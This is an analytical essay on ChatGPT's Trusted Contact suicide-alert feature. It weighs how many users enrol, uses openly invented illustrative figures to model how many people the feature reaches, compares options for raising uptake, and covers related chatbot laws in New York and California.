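None of these programmes used software to decide when to involve a friend or relative. The people who ran them already knew who was at risk, because the patients had come to a hospital or staff had asked them. Trusted Contact has to detect risk from what someone types. Even if a call from a contact helps as much as a safety plan does, it can help only when every earlier step works. If the software flagged 80% of crises, reviewers approved 80% of those flags, contacts saw 80% of the alerts in time, and users answered 80% of the resulting calls, contacts would get through in only 41% of crises.

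The Sona trial tested part of this sequence, but its alerts went to clinicians, who reached fewer than half of the participants they were alerted about. Ruth may be more willing to answer her brother than a clinician she doesn't know.

If OpenAI studied outcomes, comparing enrolled users with everyone else would not show much about whether the feature helps. People who enrol have somebody they trust and are willing to ask for help, so they would probably do better even if OpenAI never sent an alert. A fairer test would invite a random half of a large group of users to enrol, then compare everyone who was invited, including those who ignored the invitation, with everyone who was not.

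Such a test would have to be large. Suppose the users were at the same risk as the patients Stanley and colleagues studied, and having a trusted contact helped them as much as the safety plan and calls appeared to. If everyone who was invited enrolled, researchers would need about 1,200 people in each half for a good chance of detecting the effect. If only one in four enrolled, the average benefit would shrink to a quarter, and researchers would need about 23,000 in each half. ChatGPT has more than enough users for that. It would be harder to find out what happened to them, because a user who stops writing may have recovered, switched to another chatbot or died. King and colleagues knew their participants' names, so they could look them up in the national death records. OpenAI would need its users' permission to do the same.

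## Whether people use a safety option they must find for themselves

Trusted Contact protects people only if they named a contact before the crisis and that person agreed. NPR's journalists had never heard about the setting from ChatGPT itself, so for now the number of people it protects may depend largely on how many happen to read or hear about it elsewhere.

### How enrolment limits the result

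Four things have to happen before a trusted contact gets through to someone in a suicidal crisis. The user must have named a contact, the contact must have accepted, OpenAI must detect the crisis and approve an alert, and the alert must lead to a conversation between the two of them. The share of crises in which all this happens is:

share who name a contact × share whose contact accepts × share of crises detected × share of alerts that lead to contact

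OpenAI has published none of these four figures, so the values below are invented. The starting assumptions are that 2% of users name a contact, 70% of those contacts accept, OpenAI detects 60% of crises, and half of the alerts lead to contact.

| Change | Named | Accepted | Detected | Led to contact | People reached per 10,000 crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 42 |
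| Every contact accepts | 2% | 100% | 60% | 50% | 60 |
| OpenAI detects every crisis | 2% | 70% | 100% | 50% | 70 |
| Every alert leads to contact | 2% | 70% | 60% | 100% | 84 |
| All three of these improvements | 2% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 200 |
| Ten times as many users name a contact | 20% | 70% | 60% | 50% | 420 |

Doubling any of the four shares doubles the result, but enrolment matters most in this example because it has the most room to grow. The share of users who name a contact could rise fifty-fold from 2%, while detection can't even double from 60%. The result also can't be larger than the smallest share, so with 2% of users naming a contact, flawless software and perfectly attentive friends would still reach only 200 people in 10,000. OpenAI could reach the same number by raising enrolment to about 9.5% and changing nothing else.

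If people who later have a crisis were half as likely as other users to name a contact, 42 would become 21.

The shares also affect one another. Users who sign up only because an app keeps asking them may choose a less suitable contact than users who went looking for the setting do. Suppose ten times as many people name a contact, but the rates of acceptance and successful contact both fall by half. The result is 105 people instead of 420, which is still two and a half times the starting figure.

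### How many people use optional safety tools

OpenAI's public statements give little idea of how large the first share is. The company told NPR that Trusted Contact had seen "good adoption", and in February 2026 it reported "encouraging engagement from families" with its parental controls, but it gave no numbers in either case.

Social networks have revealed more about their parental supervision tools. Like Trusted Contact, these tools are optional, have to be found in a menu, and work only when two people take part.

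Spiegel (2024), the chief executive of Snapchat's maker Snap, reported in written answers to the US Senate that about 400,000 teenagers had linked their accounts to a parent's through the app's Family Center. Snapchat had about 60 million daily users aged 13 to 17 in 2023, so roughly 0.7% of them had a linked parent. The share of all teenage users was probably lower, because some use the app less than daily.

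Instagram did better, though the evidence is weaker. Social Media Today quotes a Washington Post report that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had turned on parental supervision by the end of 2022. The Post's sources were anonymous, and "fewer than 10%" could mean 9% or 1%. Meta, which owns Instagram, announced in *New Supervision Tools Give Parents Insights Into Their Teen’s Algorithm and More* (2026) that the number of American teenagers under supervision had more than doubled in a year, and took this as a sign that families find the tools useful. It may be, but the number could still be small.

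If Trusted Contact had Snapchat's rate of 0.7%, the invented chain would reach about 14 people in 10,000 crises, compared with 210 at a rate of 10%.

Parents' use of supervision tools is an imperfect guide to whether adults will choose Trusted Contact for themselves. Many teenagers will resist supervision because it lets a parent monitor them all year. Adults should be more willing to use Trusted Contact, which does nothing until something goes badly wrong. But worried parents are acting for someone else, and it is probably easier to imagine a crisis in your child's life than in your own. People have also had only a few months to adopt Trusted Contact.

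In a survey, the Family Online Safety Institute, an American non-profit, asked parents who had never used parental controls why they hadn't. The most common answers were that they trusted their child to behave sensibly (41%) and already had rules about internet use (39%). Eighteen percent weren't sure how to use the controls, and only 8% didn't know they existed.

This complicates the case for better publicity. Most of the reasons for not using the controls would have remained even if every parent in the survey had known about them and how to use them. I expect something similar with Trusted Contact, because people who feel well will often think the feature is for somebody else.

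 Parental controls have been around for decades, though, and ChatGPT's setting is months old, so ignorance probably explains far more of its missing users.

### What happens when people have to choose

People often leave a setting alone because they never get round to deciding. In a 2003 experiment published in *Science*, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people online whether they would be organ donors. Of those who had to opt in, 42% agreed. Of those who counted as donors unless they opted out, 82% stayed in. A third group had to choose with no default, and 79% agreed.

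In their 2009 paper *Optimal Defaults and Active Decisions*, Gabriel Carroll and colleagues found a similar pattern with real decisions. When an American company required new employees to say yes or no to its retirement savings plan, the share who joined at the start was 28 percentage points higher than when employees had to sign up on their own initiative.

OpenAI already alerts teenagers' linked parents by default, unless the parents opt out. It can't enrol adults by default because it doesn't know whom to alert. The user has to name a contact, and that person has to agree. But OpenAI could require a choice by showing every adult a screen with buttons to add a contact or decline.

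The effect would almost certainly be smaller than in either study, because naming a trusted contact means telling someone close to you that you might one day be suicidal. Agreeing to be a donor in an online experiment takes one click and commits nobody, and joining a savings plan requires no such disclosure. Many users would press the second button, but they would at least have heard of the feature and might remember it later.

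### Four ways to reach more users

Holly Wilcox, the Johns Hopkins suicide prevention expert, told NPR it would be ideal to offer the feature to all users "when they are not yet in an emergency". Onboarding is the obvious time to do this, and NPR compared it to listing an emergency contact at a doctor's office.

The comparison works for effort but less well for consent. A patient who writes down her husband's number doesn't have to think about why the clinic might call him. OpenAI could copy the form and just ask for an emergency contact, and more people would probably fill it in. But they wouldn't know that the trigger is talk of suicide, or that enrolling means a stranger may read their chats. A screen that explains this will alarm some newcomers, but the honest version seems clearly better, even if fewer people enroll.

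Onboarding also misses everyone who already has an account. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by a third between February and late September 2026. If OpenAI had added the question when it launched Trusted Contact in May, the new users who saw it would have made up at most about a quarter of the September audience, unless many older users had left.

Periodic reminders would reach those older users but would also annoy them, and people learn to dismiss notices they see repeatedly. OpenAI would also have to decide who gets the reminders. Nearly all of them would go to people in no danger if everybody got them. If OpenAI reminded only users whose chats suggested low mood, those users would learn from the notice that software had been assessing their mental health, and anyone who saw their screen might conclude the same.

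A yearly reminder to people who have already enrolled is easier to justify. Friends move away, couples separate, and phone numbers change. If one contact in ten became unsuitable each year, more than a quarter would be unsuitable after three years. A short message asking Ruth whether Colin is still the right person would catch some of these cases and wouldn't surprise her, because she set up the feature herself.

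OpenAI says ChatGPT may already suggest Trusted Contact when a user types about suicidal distress. This reaches the people most likely to need the feature, but when they are least able to fill in a form. Ursula Whiteside, who found the set-up simple, told NPR that it might have been harder to follow if she had been "super duper upset". OpenAI recommends talking to the contact first about what kind of check-in would help. Few people in a crisis can do that, and some will enter the first person who comes to mind, perhaps a partner who has just left them.

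The message button that OpenAI proposed in August 2025 would suit a crisis better because the contact doesn't have to accept anything first. ChatGPT could then suggest enrolling a few days later, when the user is rested and still remembers why it might be useful. The suggestion would keep much of the relevance it would have during a crisis, and the user could consider it more calmly, closer to how they would during onboarding.

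OpenAI could go further and require every ChatGPT user to enrol. This would raise the first share in the chain to nearly 100% on paper, but the other three would fall. People who didn't want a contact could invent one, enter a second email address of their own, or use another chatbot. Suppose that only 30% of the contacts were real people who accepted, that OpenAI detected 40% of crises because many users had moved elsewhere or become guarded, and that one alert in five led to contact. The feature would then reach 240 people in 10,000, fewer than the 420 reached when 20% of users named a contact willingly.

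The moral objections to requiring a trusted contact are stronger than the practical ones. Arthur Evans of the American Psychological Association praised the feature in OpenAI's launch post for helping people name someone "while preserving their choice and autonomy", and a requirement would remove both. It would shut out people who have nobody to name, who are often the loneliest. It would also give the contact a veto, since a user whose sister declined the invitation would lose access to ChatGPT until somebody else accepted.

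Contacts have interests too. In some countries OpenAI must state a legal basis for handling their details, and it cites its legitimate interest in protecting people's life, health and safety. That basis is easier to defend for a friend whom a user chose carefully than for hundreds of millions of people whom users named only because sign-up required it.

Of these options, the best starting point seems to be asking every adult once, including existing users, with an easy way to decline, and then suggesting the feature again in the days after a crisis. OpenAI could test this fairly quickly by showing different wordings to randomly chosen groups. It would need to count the accepted invitations in each group and the people who closed the app at that screen.

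### A trained person instead of a friend

A better sign-up screen wouldn't address Wilcox's complaint that the feature leaves the responsibility with the user. Her proposal to NPR, that a trained person join the conversation, would be a much bigger change.

The great advantage is that nobody has to enrol, so the first two shares in the chain no longer apply and only detection and the user's willingness to talk matter. If OpenAI detected 60% of crises, as in the first example, and one user in ten agreed to speak to the trained person, the offer would reach 600 people in 10,000, compared with 42 for Trusted Contact. It would also reach people with no one to name. Someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who hid her thoughts from everyone she knew, might find a stranger easier to talk to.

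Staffing would be the main obstacle. Suppose again that one in ten accepted, this time of the roughly 1.8 million users who may show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, and that each conversation lasted half an hour. Those conversations would take 90,000 hours a week, which would require 3,000 counsellors each talking to users for 30 hours. They would have to cover all hours and dozens of languages, and false alarms would add to the load.

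Users might also object to someone appearing in what they thought was a private conversation. Asking them first would be less of a shock, but it would again leave the first step to a person in distress.

A direct link to 988 is less ambitious, and part of it already exists. According to OpenAI's *Crisis Helpline Support in ChatGPT*, the company works with the organisation ThroughLine to show users local helplines they can contact with one click. A small message such as "Help is available" may appear when the software detects possible distress, including on web pages someone reads in OpenAI's browser, Atlas.

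ChatGPT doesn't pass any of the conversation to the counsellor, so the user has to explain everything again from the beginning. It could offer to write a short summary, let the user edit it, and send it only with permission. That might spare an exhausted person from repeating what is hardest to say. But callers don't have to give a name, and some may value their anonymity too much to send anything from an account linked to their email address.

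Helplines would also need more counsellors to handle more referrals. OpenAI warns on the same page that helplines can be busy and advises people to keep trying or switch to text or chat. If ChatGPT sent many more people to 988 and nobody paid for extra staff, waits could grow for everyone, including people who had never used a chatbot.

### What OpenAI changed after NPR's report

OpenAI's release notes still did not mention Trusted Contact in mid-November. The Romanian edition, *Note de lansare* (2026), covers 12 to 16 November and lists a payment wallet, healthcare plugins and new tools for administrators. Like the notes up to 30 October, it gives no enrolment figure and mentions no new onboarding question.

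On 10 November, OpenAI announced in its *Release notes* (2026) that it was retiring two older versions of its voice software, Advanced Voice and Standard Voice. OpenAI had told NPR it was working on bringing Trusted Contact to spoken conversations. Having fewer voice systems to maintain may make that easier, but the announcement is not evidence that OpenAI has done it.

Another change could make alerts more important. On 20 October, OpenAI introduced locked chats, which let users hide selected conversations from the ordinary history and search and open them only with a PIN or the device's security check. People have many good reasons to want this, and someone who lives with a controlling partner may badly need it. But Rottenberg's family learned what she had told ChatGPT because a friend looked through her laptop. Relatives are less likely to find a locked conversation, whether in time to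 help or afterwards.

### Other companies

Meta's closest feature is for parents who supervise a teenager's account. Meta says they can see the topics the teenager has asked Meta AI about in the past seven days. A parent therefore regularly sees ordinary topics, while OpenAI's trusted contact hears nothing until a reviewer approves an alert. Meta's tool could reveal a worrying pattern earlier, but it is far more intrusive, and an adult who wants a friend to look out for her can't use it.

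In December 2025, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, said its software looks for signs of suicide risk in a conversation and shows a banner that directs the user to a helpline, also supplied through ThroughLine. This protects people who have set nothing up, but as with ChatGPT's own helpline messages, the user still has to contact the helpline.

A contact named in ChatGPT receives no alert about what the user types into Claude. Letting people name one contact for several chatbots would partly solve this, but competing companies would have to exchange sensitive information.

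### What the law requires

Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that voluntary measures matter but regulation should also play a role, so that companies find errors before releasing a product. Two American states had passed laws on chatbots and suicide before Trusted Contact existed.

New York's law on AI companions, in effect since November 2025, requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and to refer the user to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, requires companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for preventing suicidal content, including referrals to a crisis service, and to publish its details on their websites.

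Whether these laws cover ChatGPT depends on how they define a companion. California's definition covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, with exceptions for bots used only for purposes such as customer service. ChatGPT remembers earlier chats and will play a therapist called Harry, so it plausibly qualifies. New York's definition is harder to apply because it covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship, and OpenAI could argue that it designed ChatGPT as a general assistant.

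The answer makes little difference to Trusted Contact. As enacted, both laws require a referral to a crisis service, which ChatGPT is already trained to give. Neither requires a company to let users name a friend or relative as a contact, or to tell users about such a feature if it has one.

Courts can also impose safety requirements. In August 2026, a New Mexico court ordered Meta to overhaul its safeguards for teenagers on Facebook and Instagram, including protections involving AI chatbots, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. The order applies to Meta and concerns minors, so it doesn't directly help adults who use ChatGPT.

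From July 2027, California's SB 243 will require operators to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many times they referred users to a crisis service. If the law covers ChatGPT, outsiders will learn how often it gives out a helpline number, but OpenAI could still keep the number of Trusted Contact alerts private.
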